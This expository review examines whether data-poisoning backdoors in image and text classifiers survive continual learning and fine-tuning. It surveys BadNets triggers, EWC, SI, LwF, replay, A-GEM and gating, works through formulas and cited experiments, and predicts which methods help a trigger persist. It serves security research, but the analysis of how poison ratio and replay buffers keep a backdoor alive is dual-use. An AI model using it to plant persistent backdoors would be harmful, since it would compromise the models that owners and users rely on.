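# Backdoor persistence in continually and incrementally trained models

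## Backdoors, continual learning and forgetting

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Owners usually keep training their models on new data after putting them into use, but most research on backdoors has assumed that a model stays fixed once training ends. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, so a backdoor might fade without anyone noticing it, or it might survive every update.

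### A patch in the corner of an image

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary image classifier that classifies those digits with 99.5% accuracy. Gu et al. copied randomly chosen training images, brightened either one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, and added the altered copies to the training set with false labels, such as 5 for an image of a 1. They then trained the network on the mixture. That corner is dark in every genuine image, so the bright pixels never appear there by accident.

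The resulting network classified clean digits about as accurately as one without a backdoor. With the single-pixel trigger, its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, so an owner who tested it on held-out clean images would have found nothing wrong. On test images containing the trigger, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

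Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector labelled about 90% of the stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

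A backdoored sign detector has to classify the sign and detect the sticker. Two separate networks could do this, with a switch between their outputs, but the attacker usually cannot change the architecture, so training has to fit both jobs into a single set of weights. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded to the patch. In the sign detector, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was present. The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, which later training can change.

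Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, generalized this picture into a definition. A backdoored model θ* performs two tasks with the same outputs. It returns the correct answer on an ordinary input x, θ*(x) = y, and the attacker's answer on an input x* with the trigger, θ*(x*) = y*. The trigger need not be a patch. They also built "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers occur in natural inputs, such as a film-review classifier that rates every review containing a certain name as positive. Under their definition, a backdoor is a hidden task learned early and followed by other tasks, so whether it survives is the kind of question that researchers who study forgetting already ask.

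### Terms and measures

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack by its trigger, the target label that triggered inputs should receive, and the poison ratio, which is the fraction of training examples that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues' digit attack still worked when patched images made up 10% of the training set. Later attacks need a far lower ratio. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried ratios from 5% down to 0.1%, or from 3,000 down to 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

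Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by its attack success rate (ASR) and the model's clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs high clean accuracy as well as high ASR, because a model that fails on clean inputs will not pass its owner's tests.

A targeted attack succeeds if the trigger makes the model give one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit". In an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts, and experimenters usually report how far accuracy on triggered inputs falls. In a model that keeps learning, forgetting can also lower this accuracy, because a network that has forgotten how to read a digit will get the patched digit wrong too. Low accuracy on triggered inputs is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the model is still accurate on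 the same inputs without the trigger.

Persistence is how well a backdoor still works after later training on clean data. It equals the attack success rate (ASR) after that training divided by the ASR when the attacker implanted the backdoor. If a trigger worked on 90% of inputs at first and on 45% after five updates, its persistence is one half.

### Why models keep learning, and what they forget

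Owners update their models mainly because real-world data drift away from the training data. Li and colleagues imitated this drift by rotating MNIST digits four degrees at a time. After fifteen steps, the accuracy of a network that was never updated fell from 99% to 46%. Owners also update models to recognize new classes, to correct errors, and because some devices need to adapt on the spot. Institutions that cannot share private data may also pass one model around, each training it on its own records. Zhong and colleagues treat this arrangement as a natural target for attack.

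The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain from scratch on all the data, old and new. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry often do this despite the resources it takes. Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the most widely used response to drift. Fine-tuning means training a model further from its existing weights, usually in small steps. They cite an image network that takes more than six days to train from scratch but an hour to fine-tune. Continual learning, also called incremental learning, is the broader field of training one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches without starting over.

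Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data caused drastic losses, contrary to researchers' hope in the 1980s that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that training moves the weights toward values that suit the new task, which are likely to differ from those that suited the old one. The same network can learn both tasks if the examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

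Forgetting is severe even on easy problems. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained a small network on the MNIST digits two at a time, with nothing to prevent forgetting, and then tested it on all ten. It scored 19.9%, about what it would score if it classified only the last two digits correctly. The same network trained on all the digits together scored 97.9%.

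### Three families of remedy

Regularization methods add a penalty during later training to preserve what the network learned from earlier tasks. Some, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), score each weight by its importance to those tasks and penalize changes to important weights more heavily. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead records the old network's outputs for the new images and penalizes the updated network for departing from them.

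Replay methods mix examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. These examples may be stored data or imitations generated by a second network, as in deep generative replay (DGR). Replay is the closest method to training on all tasks mixed together, where forgetting does not arise. It requires extra memory and computation, and privacy rules may forbid storing the old data.

The remaining family of methods gives each task its own parameters. A designer can add components for each task or use different subsets of neurons for different tasks, as context-dependent gating (XdG) does. At the extreme, each task gets a separate network, which prevents forgetting but also prevents tasks from benefiting from what was learned on others.

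Studies sometimes place the same method in different families, so an average for "regularization methods" may cover different methods in different studies. Van de Ven and Tolias classify LwF as replay because it labels images with the old network's answers and trains on them again, but most later work calls it regularization. Zhong and colleagues place XdG among the methods that separate parameters, whereas Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, list it under regularization.

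All of these methods trade off keeping old knowledge (stability) against learning new knowledge (plasticity). A network that cannot change at all keeps its old knowledge but cannot learn anything new.

### Three settings and two benchmarks

The difficulty of avoiding forgetting depends on what the model must work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the model always knows which task it is doing, as a musician knows whether the instrument is a piano or a violin. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when a driver used to dry roads encounters snow. In class-incremental learning, the model learns new classes over time and must tell all of them apart. A model that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later must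 also distinguish a cat from a cow.

Two benchmarks, Split CIFAR-10 and Permuted MNIST, recur in the backdoor experiments. Split CIFAR-10 divides CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images per task. Permuted MNIST usually has ten tasks. Each task contains all ten digits but shuffles their pixels in its own fixed order. The images look like noise to a person but retain all their information. Split MNIST, which van de Ven and Tolias used for the test above, divides the digits into five tasks of two digits each.

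Either benchmark can be used for all three settings. The table gives the question the model must answer in each setting and the average accuracies that van de Ven and Tolias measured on Permuted MNIST after all ten tasks.

| Setting | Question in Split CIFAR-10 | Question in Permuted MNIST | No protection | EWC | DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the pair of classes, which of the two is it? | Given the shuffle, which digit is it? | 81.8% | 94.7% | 92.5% |
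| Domain-incremental | With the pair unknown, is it a first or a second class? | With the shuffle unknown, which digit is it? | 78.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten classes is it? | Which digit is it, and which shuffle? | 17.3% | 25.0% | 92.2% |

EWC works well in the first two settings but fails in the third, where only replay kept accuracy high. Zhong and colleagues therefore left regularization methods out of their class-incremental tests.

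The setting also changes what a backdoor can do. Task-incremental networks usually have separate output units for each task, so the unit for the attacker's target label is not used when the model works on another task. A trigger planted in one task can then disturb the others only through the layers they share. The ASR expected by chance also depends on the setting. In the first two settings of Split CIFAR-10 there are only two possible answers, so a network that guesses will give the target label about half the time, and an ASR of 50% is no evidence that a backdoor survived. With ten classes, an ASR of 50% would be far above chance.

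### Two opposed expectations

On one view, later training should erase a backdoor as it erases other old knowledge. Li and colleagues expected the attack success rate (ASR) to fall with each update, because every round of clean data dilutes the influence of the poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues apply the argument to continual learning, where the weights may change so much from one task to the next that the trigger loses its effect.

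Zhong and colleagues expect the reverse when a method against forgetting is used. Such a method is designed to preserve what the network learned earlier, and it cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from the rest. Replay might even spread the trigger, since it trains on old and new examples together.

Neither argument is conclusive. Clean data contain no triggers, so no new example shows the model a patched 1 with its correct label. If the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images, ordinary training will tend to change the weights attached to them very little, and any erasure must be a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. Earlier studies, which Li and colleagues cite, had found that fine-tuning was a poor way to remove a backdoor from a model that was otherwise fixed. The opposite expectation is also doubtful. If a method cannot preserve what a model has learned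 about the digits themselves, as with EWC in the class-incremental setting, there is little reason to expect it to preserve the model's response to a patch.

### Who can attack, and when

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they control, including the training data, the model and the source code. It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test inputs. This is true of a patch, which someone must add to the image at test time, but not of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's semantic triggers, which an innocent user can set off.

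The weakest attacker in the experiments poisons one batch of data. Li and colleagues' attacker alters part of either the original training set or the data for a single update, knows nothing about the network's design or weights, and has no further access. Zhong and colleagues' attacker likewise sees only the current task's data. Some attackers cannot change the labels and must hide the trigger in correctly labelled examples (a clean-label attack).

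Someone who releases a pre-trained model has much more freedom. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can change the training procedure in any way, or set the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the user's accuracy checks. The user downloads the model and trains it further on trustworthy data. Guo and colleagues study a related attacker who controls training for only one task, with every later task clean. Both attackers need the backdoor to persist because they cannot plant the trigger again.

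An attacker may also alter the training code, for example in an open-source library. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The altered code creates poisoned examples during training and adds the model's error on them to the training loss. In continual learning, the same code may run again for every task, as it does in one of Guo and colleagues' two attacks. A high ASR at the end of such a run is weaker evidence of persistence than the same ASR after clean updates, because the code could have replanted the backdoor during each task.

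## What each method against forgetting does to a trigger

Each method against forgetting preserves only part of what a network has learned, such as the values of certain weights or the network's outputs on certain images. The method helps a backdoor survive only if the trigger has affected that part. The original papers give formulas for what each method preserves, so one can work out what should happen to a backdoor before looking at any experiment. In what follows, the attacker poisons the first task and all later data are clean, unless stated otherwise. The worked numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

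### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC. After task A, the network learns task B by minimizing

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The first term is the loss on task B. In the second, wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on weight i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more. When they applied the same penalty strength to every weight, the network had too little spare capacity to learn task B properly.

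Suppose that a backdoor depends on a single weight w, which equals 1 after the poisoned task, and that the new task pulls w towards 0 with strength a. The total loss is then (a/2)w² + (λF/2)(w − 1)². It is lowest where the two pulls balance, aw = λF(1 − w), so w settles at

w = λF / (a + λF)

If λF = 9a, w ends at 0.9 and the backdoor is nearly intact. If λF = 0.1a, w ends at 0.09 and little of it is left.

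How far w moves from 1 depends on the size of λF relative to a. For a backdoor both may be tiny, since clean images barely move weights that only the patch uses. If a = 0, w stays at 1 even if F is also zero. In practice a is rarely exactly zero, because the neurons that detect the patch may respond faintly to clean images and many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

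The position of the anchor matters too. The original EWC adds a separate penalty for each earlier task and keeps all the old anchors. Online EWC, which van de Ven and Tolias also tested and which needs fewer resources, keeps a single penalty anchored at the weights after the most recent task, so the anchor moves with the weights. If λF = 9a again and later tasks add nothing to w's importance, the original version holds w at 0.9 however many tasks follow. In the online version, w loses a tenth of its value with each task and falls to 0.59 after five.

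### Whether the trigger enters F

The Fisher information is an average over the old data:

Fᵢ = E_x E_y [(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²]

Here x is an old input and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions for x. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that papers rarely say how they compute this average and that public code does it in several ways. Some programs use all the old training data, others use a sample, and many use the training set's labels instead of the network's predicted ones. On Split CIFAR-10, EWC's best accuracy ranged only from 83.3% to 84.9% depending on the method, compared with 69.5% without EWC, but the choice of method could affect a backdoor much more.

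Since F is an average over examples, poisoned examples count in proportion to the poison ratio ρ:

F = ρ F_trigger + (1 − ρ) F_clean

For a weight that only patched images use, F_clean is zero. Suppose λF would equal 9a if every old image used that weight. At a poison ratio of 5%, λF falls to 0.45a and w settles at 0.31. At 1%, λF falls to 0.09a and w settles at 0.08. If the owner computes F on clean data alone, the weight gets no protection, and any steady pull will eventually erase it. This is likely to happen when someone downloads a backdoored model and has only trustworthy data.

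EWC protects a weight much more strongly if both the patch and the digits depend on it, because the digits alone give it a high F. EWC then preserves the backdoor along with the digits, even when no poisoned images were used to calculate F.

F also depends on which images happen to be sampled. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 training images were enough for a reasonably stable estimate of F on CIFAR-10. At low poison ratios, 200 random images may include no poisoned ones, in which case the owner unknowingly computes a clean F from a poisoned dataset.

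### Why confident predictions get little protection

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, worked out F for the weights that feed the final scores of a classifier. When the calculation uses the training labels, the importance of the weights for class k is

F = E[(p_k − y_k)² (∂z_k / ∂w_k)²]

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, z_k is the raw score behind it, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 90%, the first factor is 0.01. At 99% it is 0.0001. The better the network has learned an example, the less that example contributes to F. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same effect for weights throughout the network and notes that a small gradient at the end of training need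 not make the old behaviour unimportant.

This effect can make EWC's penalty negligible. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss when F was computed after training had converged, and fixed this by computing F at the tenth pass through the data instead. Van de Ven and Tolias had a similar problem on Split MNIST, where telling two digits apart is so easy that they needed values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual.

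Backdoors are also easy to learn, as the near-perfect success of Gu and colleagues' patched digits showed. A poisoned example therefore probably adds little to F, both because it is rare and because the network classifies it confidently. The size of the confidence effect depends on how F is calculated. Suppose the network is 90% confident on clean images and 99% confident on patched ones. If F is calculated with the training labels, each patched image contributes a hundredth as much as a clean one. Averaging over the network's own predictions instead changes the first factor to p(1 − p), and a patched image then contributes about a ninth as much.

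Repairs to EWC may therefore help the attacker. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the raw scores while computing F, so that confident examples produce large values instead of vanishing ones. A model trained with their method forgets less on clean tasks. If the training data include poisoned images, the method should also protect the backdoor better than ordinary EWC does.

### Synaptic intelligence

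SI uses the same kind of spring but measures importance during training instead of at the end. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, add this penalty to the loss on the new task:

c Σᵢ Ωᵢ (wᵢ − w̃ᵢ)², with Ωᵢ = Σ_tasks ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

At each training step, multiplying a weight's gradient by the change in that weight gives the weight's share of the change in loss. ωᵢ is the sum of these shares over a task, with the sign reversed, so it measures how much weight i contributed to lowering the loss. Δᵢ is the distance the weight moved over the task, ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, w̃ᵢ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

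SI scores each weight's importance during training, so an owner who trains on poisoned data cannot keep the trigger from influencing the scores. High confidence at the end of training doesn't lower them either, because they accumulated while the network was still learning the trigger. SI should therefore protect a backdoor more reliably than EWC.

The poison ratio still limits how much loss reduction can be credited to the backdoor's weights. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 per image. If 1% of the images carry the patch and their loss falls to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.023, which is divided among all the weights involved in the backdoor. Clean images can contribute a reduction of about 2.28. Dividing by Δᵢ² can make up some of the difference for weights that moved little. A weight credited with the whole 0.023 has an importance of about 2.3 if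 it moved by 0.1, but only 0.023 if it moved by 1.

Synaptic Intelligence (SI) does not protect a backdoor already in a downloaded model. Its importance scores start at zero when the owner begins training, and training on clean data does not raise the scores of weights used only for the trigger patch.

For both EWC and SI, the owner sets the penalty strength based on clean tasks. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for SI in networks that model physical systems, weak penalties failed to prevent forgetting, while strong ones preserved the first task but stopped the network from learning even the second. A backdoor that survives under a very strong penalty may therefore be in a model that learns new tasks too poorly for anyone to use.

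### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, record the old network's output probabilities for the old classes, y_o, on every image of the new task. The network then trains on the new labels while keeping its current probabilities ŷ_o close to the recorded ones:

L = L_new + λ_o L_old, with L_old = −Σ y′_o log ŷ′_o

They also include weight decay. The primes mark softened probabilities, computed by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2, which turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, so small probabilities carry more weight in the match.

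LwF records outputs only on the new images, none of which carries the patch. A backdoored network must behave like a clean one on such images to stay hidden, so the penalty is about the same whether the network keeps or loses the rule for the patch. LwF should therefore neither preserve nor remove the backdoor. Li and Hoiem themselves warn that the new images may be a poor sample of the old task's domain, and patched images are an extreme case because the sample contains none.

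Results on clean tasks support this reasoning by showing that what LwF preserves depends on the images on which it compares the old and new networks. On Split MNIST, where one pair of digits looks somewhat like another, LwF reached 99.6% in the task-incremental setting. On Permuted MNIST, where the images of different tasks share nothing, van de Ven and Tolias measured 69.8%, worse than the 81.8% of a network with no protection. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a network on photographs of house numbers and then on MNIST digits. Its accuracy on house numbers dropped under ordinary LwF, but it kept most of that accuracy when they matched the old outputs on generated images of house numbers instead.

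LwF can preserve a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in the new data. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review classifier, for example, the trigger is a name. If new reviews contain that name, LwF records the old network's answer for them, "positive", and trains the updated network to keep giving it. The correct labels of the new reviews counteract this training when the old and new tasks share the same outputs, but nothing counteracts it when each task has its own.

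### Replay from stored examples

Replay adds the loss on old examples to the loss on new ones. In their experiments with generated examples, van de Ven and Tolias weight the two by the number of tasks so far, N:

L = (1/N) L_new + (1 − 1/N) L_replay

By the fifth task, old examples account for 80% of the loss. If these are stored examples and some carry the patch and the attacker's label, every later task trains the model on the backdoor again.

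The effect on a trigger depends mainly on whether the buffer of stored examples contains any poisoned ones. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) fills its buffer uniformly at random, with 250 examples per task for Permuted MNIST and 65 for a split version of CIFAR-100. If a buffer holds n random examples from a large dataset with poison ratio ρ, the chance that none is poisoned is (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

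| Poison ratio | Expected number poisoned in a buffer of 200 | Chance of none in 200 | Chance of none in 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 94% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 52% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.004% | 4% |

A buffer of 200 almost certainly contains the trigger at a ratio of 5% and usually does not at 0.1%. Around 1%, the outcome depends partly on chance, so two runs of the same attack could end very differently.

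If a replay buffer holds 200 examples, two of them poisoned, and the network draws 128 examples at each of 2,000 training steps, it sees the two patched images about 2,560 times between them in a single later task. It could in principle memorize those images and lose the general rule. But a network that still has the backdoor already outputs the labels stored with them, so replaying them doesn't push it to change the rule, and corrects it as soon as the rule begins to fail. If the buffer holds only clean examples, replay helps the network keep classifying digits correctly but doesn't directly preserve its response to the patch.

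### Generative replay

Shin and colleagues call the network that imitates old data the generator, and they have the old classifier label its images. With S for the classifier, w_i for its weights during task i, and G for the generator from the previous task, the training loss is

r E_(x,y)[L(S(x; w_i), y)] + (1 − r) E_(x′∼G)[L(S(x′; w_i), S(x′; w_(i−1)))]

where r is the share of real data in the mixture and has nothing to do with the poison ratio.

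The trigger enters the replayed data only if the generator reproduces the patch and the old classifier still responds to it. The old classifier then gives the generated samples the attacker's label, so the poisoned labels in the original dataset are no longer needed. Zhong and colleagues found the patch in generated digits, as a later section describes.

The generator also learns each time from a mixture of new images and its predecessor's output, so errors can build up. Shin and colleagues tested this on ordinary digits by training five classifiers in sequence. After the first, each classifier learned only from the output of the previous generator and classifier. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.6%. A patch that appears in 1% of images could be reproduced less reliably than the common features of digits. If each new generator reproduced it only 80% as often as the one before, its share would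 fall from 1% to 0.33% in five rounds.

### A-GEM

A-GEM also keeps a buffer, but uses it as a check on each training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on new data and g_ref the average gradient on a random batch from the buffer. The network normally follows g. If g·g_ref is negative, the step would raise the average loss on the stored examples, and Chaudhry and colleagues replace g with the nearest gradient that does not:

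g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

The older method GEM checks each earlier task separately, while A-GEM covers them all with a single check. This makes A-GEM about 100 times faster but lets the loss rise on some examples while it falls on others.

If the buffer is poisoned, the trigger contributes to g_ref, but only as a small part of the average. Suppose a model has two weights, one for clean digits and one for the patch, and 1% of the batch is patched. If clean and patched images have gradients of equal size, g_ref = (0.99, 0.01). A new task with g = (1, −1) improves the digits and damages the backdoor. Its product with g_ref is 0.98, so A-GEM leaves the gradient unchanged. With g = (0, −1), which damages only the backdoor, the product is −0.01, so A-GEM corrects the gradient, but only to about (0.01, −1.00). This still does almost all the damage to the backdoor, because a tiny improvement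 on the digits is enough to offset it in the average.

Patched images can dominate the average gradient despite their small number if the network still classifies the stored clean images well but has begun to give patched ones a label other than the attacker's. The clean gradients are then close to zero. If the clean gradient shrinks to a thousandth of the patched one, the same correction removes about 99% of the damage. A-GEM may therefore let a backdoor weaken at first and then slow its decline. As tasks accumulate, however, the poisoned task fills a smaller part of the buffer. With ten earlier tasks of equal size and a 5% poison ratio in one of them, 0.5% of stored examples carry the patch.

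A-GEM should protect a backdoor less than ordinary replay from the same buffer, because it uses the poisoned examples only to correct the gradient computed on new data.

### Context-dependent gating

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, give each task its own subnetwork. XdG multiplies the output of each hidden unit j by a fixed switch for task t:

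hⱼ = mⱼ(t) f(uⱼ), with mⱼ(t) = 1 with probability 1 − P, and 0 otherwise

Here uⱼ is the unit's input and f is its usual response. The designer draws the switches at random for each task before training. The network must select the right set of switches at test time, so XdG works only in the task-incremental setting.

Random subnetworks overlap, so later training can alter a backdoor planted in the first task. If they had no units in common, the backdoor would last indefinitely in that task and have no effect on any other. With P = 0.8, a fifth of the units active in the first task are also active in any given later one. A weight between two hidden units changes only when both are active, so each later task can alter 4% of the first task's weights between hidden units. After nine later tasks, 69% of these weights remain unchanged. The weights from the pixels to the first hidden layer are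 more exposed because only the hidden unit can be switched off, and just 13% of them remain unchanged after the nine tasks.

The same overlap lets the trigger affect other tasks, but only weakly, because only about a fifth of the units that detect the patch are active in another task, and that task has its own output units. Masse and colleagues combined gating with a penalty on weight changes, which would further protect the shared weights under the conditions described for EWC and SI. Some experiments labelled XdG omit that penalty.

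### Predictions

The table assumes that an attacker plants a trigger patch in the first task's data and that all later data is clean. "Persistence" means that the backdoor still works on triggered images from that first task. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | How the trigger can enter what the method protects | Predicted persistence | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
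| EWC | Through poisoned data in F, or through weights shared with clean features | Higher at higher poison ratios; close to the baseline if F comes from clean data and the patch has its own weights | No difference between an F from poisoned data and one from clean data when the patch has its own weights |
| SI | Through training steps on poisoned data | Higher than under EWC for confidently learned triggers; no direct help for a backdoor in a downloaded model | EWC preserves such triggers better at equal clean accuracy |
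| LwF | Only if new images contain the trigger | Close to the baseline for a patch; higher for a natural trigger | A patch lasts much longer than under fine-tuning |
| Stored replay | Through poisoned examples in the buffer | Near 1 if the buffer holds some; close to the baseline if not | The contents of the buffer make no difference |
| Generative replay | Through generated images that show the patch | High for as long as the generator reproduces the patch | The backdoor fades while generated images still show the patch |
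| A-GEM | Through poisoned examples in the average gradient | Lower than under stored replay with the same buffer | A-GEM matches or beats stored replay |
| XdG | Through units that later tasks leave switched off | High in the poisoned task, low in other tasks | The trigger works equally well in every task |

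## Ordinary fine-tuning on new data: how many updates a backdoor survives

Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, is the baseline for the predictions about each method that adds such protection. Li and colleagues measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects a backdoor.

A backdoor's survivability is the largest number of later updates during which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a threshold, here 50%. If a trigger works on 98% of inputs when the attacker plants it, and on 80%, 60% and 45% after the next three updates, its survivability is 2. A trigger with a survivability of zero can still be harmful, since it may work on 45% of inputs after the first update.

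### Why clean data should erase a backdoor

Li and colleagues first give a theoretical reason to expect fading. At a poison ratio of ρ, the model learns by minimizing a mixture of two losses:

L_p(w) = (1 − ρ) L_clean(w) + ρ L_trigger(w)

Let w_p be the weights that minimize this mixture and w_c the weights that minimize the clean loss alone. Fine-tuning on clean data starts at w_p and moves towards w_c, so the analysis first bounds the distance between them.

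A simple version of the argument goes as follows. At w_p the pulls of the two losses cancel, which means that (1 − ρ) times the length of the clean gradient equals ρ times the length of the trigger gradient. If no trigger gradient is longer than some number G, the clean gradient at w_p is at most ρG/(1 − ρ). Now assume that the clean loss is strongly convex: it has the shape of a bowl, and its slope grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the bottom, in every direction. A small gradient is then possible only near the bottom, so

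‖w_p − w_c‖ ≤ ρG / ((1 − ρ)μ)

The theorem on the number of fine-tuning steps builds on a lemma that Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved for training on random batches. If step number t has size 1/(μt), and G² also bounds the mean squared length of the batch gradients, then after T steps

E‖w_T − w_c‖² ≤ 4G² / (μ²T)

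The model behaves like one that never saw the poison, and the trigger fails, once its weights are close enough to w_c. If a distance of ε is close enough, the lemma guarantees that the weights get there, on average, after T = 4G²/(μ²ε²) steps.

Suppose that G = 1, μ = 0.5 and ρ = 10%. The poisoned weights are then at most 0.22 away from the clean ones. If the trigger stops working once the weights are within 0.05 of the clean ones, 4/(0.25 × 0.0025) = 6,400 steps are enough to disable it, or 16 updates of 400 steps each.

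If the attacker poisons 20% of the data instead, the bound on the distance rises from 0.22 to 0.5, which suggests that a backdoor planted with more poison should last longer. The 6,400-step figure stays the same because the lemma's bound does not depend on the starting point. The lemma assumes first steps so large that they remove most of the starting point's effect. With small constant steps, the starting point does matter. If each step closes 0.5% of the remaining gap and batches add no noise, the model needs 298 steps to reach 0.05 from 0.22 and 460 steps from 0.5.

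### What the theory assumes

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks. The assumption implies that training on clean data moves every weight back towards its clean value, including weights that only the trigger uses. Whether clean data affect those weights at all is disputed, and the theorem cannot resolve this because it assumes that they do.

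Weight decay shrinks every weight, but probably too slowly to remove a backdoor by itself within fifteen updates. I roughly calculated its effect from the settings that Li and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, with batches of 512 images, and it would shrink an otherwise unused weight by only about a sixth over that period. If backdoors fade faster than that, the clean images must be changing the weights that the trigger depends on.

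The theorem also assumes the fine-tuning data come from the same distribution as the original clean data, so it does not cover drift, the main reason for updating a model.

The conclusion reverses under other assumptions. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models trained on image-text pairs, derives a bound for a single clean fine-tuning step that accounts for gradient direction. To a first approximation, a small step of size η changes the loss on triggered inputs by −η g_bd·g_ft, where g_bd is the gradient of that loss and g_ft is the gradient on the clean data. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor, and with a small enough learning rate the ASR does not fall. Because the theoretical conclusion depends on the assumptions, experiments are needed to determine how long a backdoor lasts.

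### The experiments

The study's original version, *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), used a 4-by-4-pixel yellow square as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the data by default. The 2023 revision, *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, added the theory, raised the default to 10%, and compared three kinds of trigger: a BadNets patch, a faint pattern mixed into the whole image (Blend), and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). Both versions used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, mainly with a small image classifier called ResNet-9.

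In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues trained the initial model on half of the training images. They used the other half for updates and altered it a little more each time, by rotating the images two degrees further or by shifting their brightness, hue or saturation. The attacker poisoned either the initial training data or the data for the first update, and all later updates used clean data. Li and colleagues followed each backdoor for 14 further updates, so 14 is the highest possible score, and averaged the scores over five models.

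The backdoor's survival depended heavily on how the owner updated the model. When the owner retrained from scratch on the old and new data together, the trigger kept working on 100% of inputs because the poisoned images were still in the training set. This is the extreme case of replay from stored examples, in which the buffer holds all the earlier data.

The backdoor faded gradually under fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a trigger planted during the first update stayed above 75% for an average of 0.2 further updates, above 50% for 2.4, and above 25% for 5.4. Clean accuracy never fell below 83% on CIFAR-10 or 98% on MNIST, so a general collapse in accuracy does not explain the fading.

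### Planting the backdoor early or late

A backdoor planted in the initial model usually lasted longer than one planted in an update. The table gives survivability at the 50% threshold for the 4-by-4 square in the 2022 experiments. DenseNet-121 is much deeper than ResNet-9.

| Poison ratio | CIFAR-10, initial training | CIFAR-10, first update | CIFAR-10, first update, DenseNet-121 | MNIST, initial training | MNIST, first update |
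|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| 2% | 6.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 0.4 |
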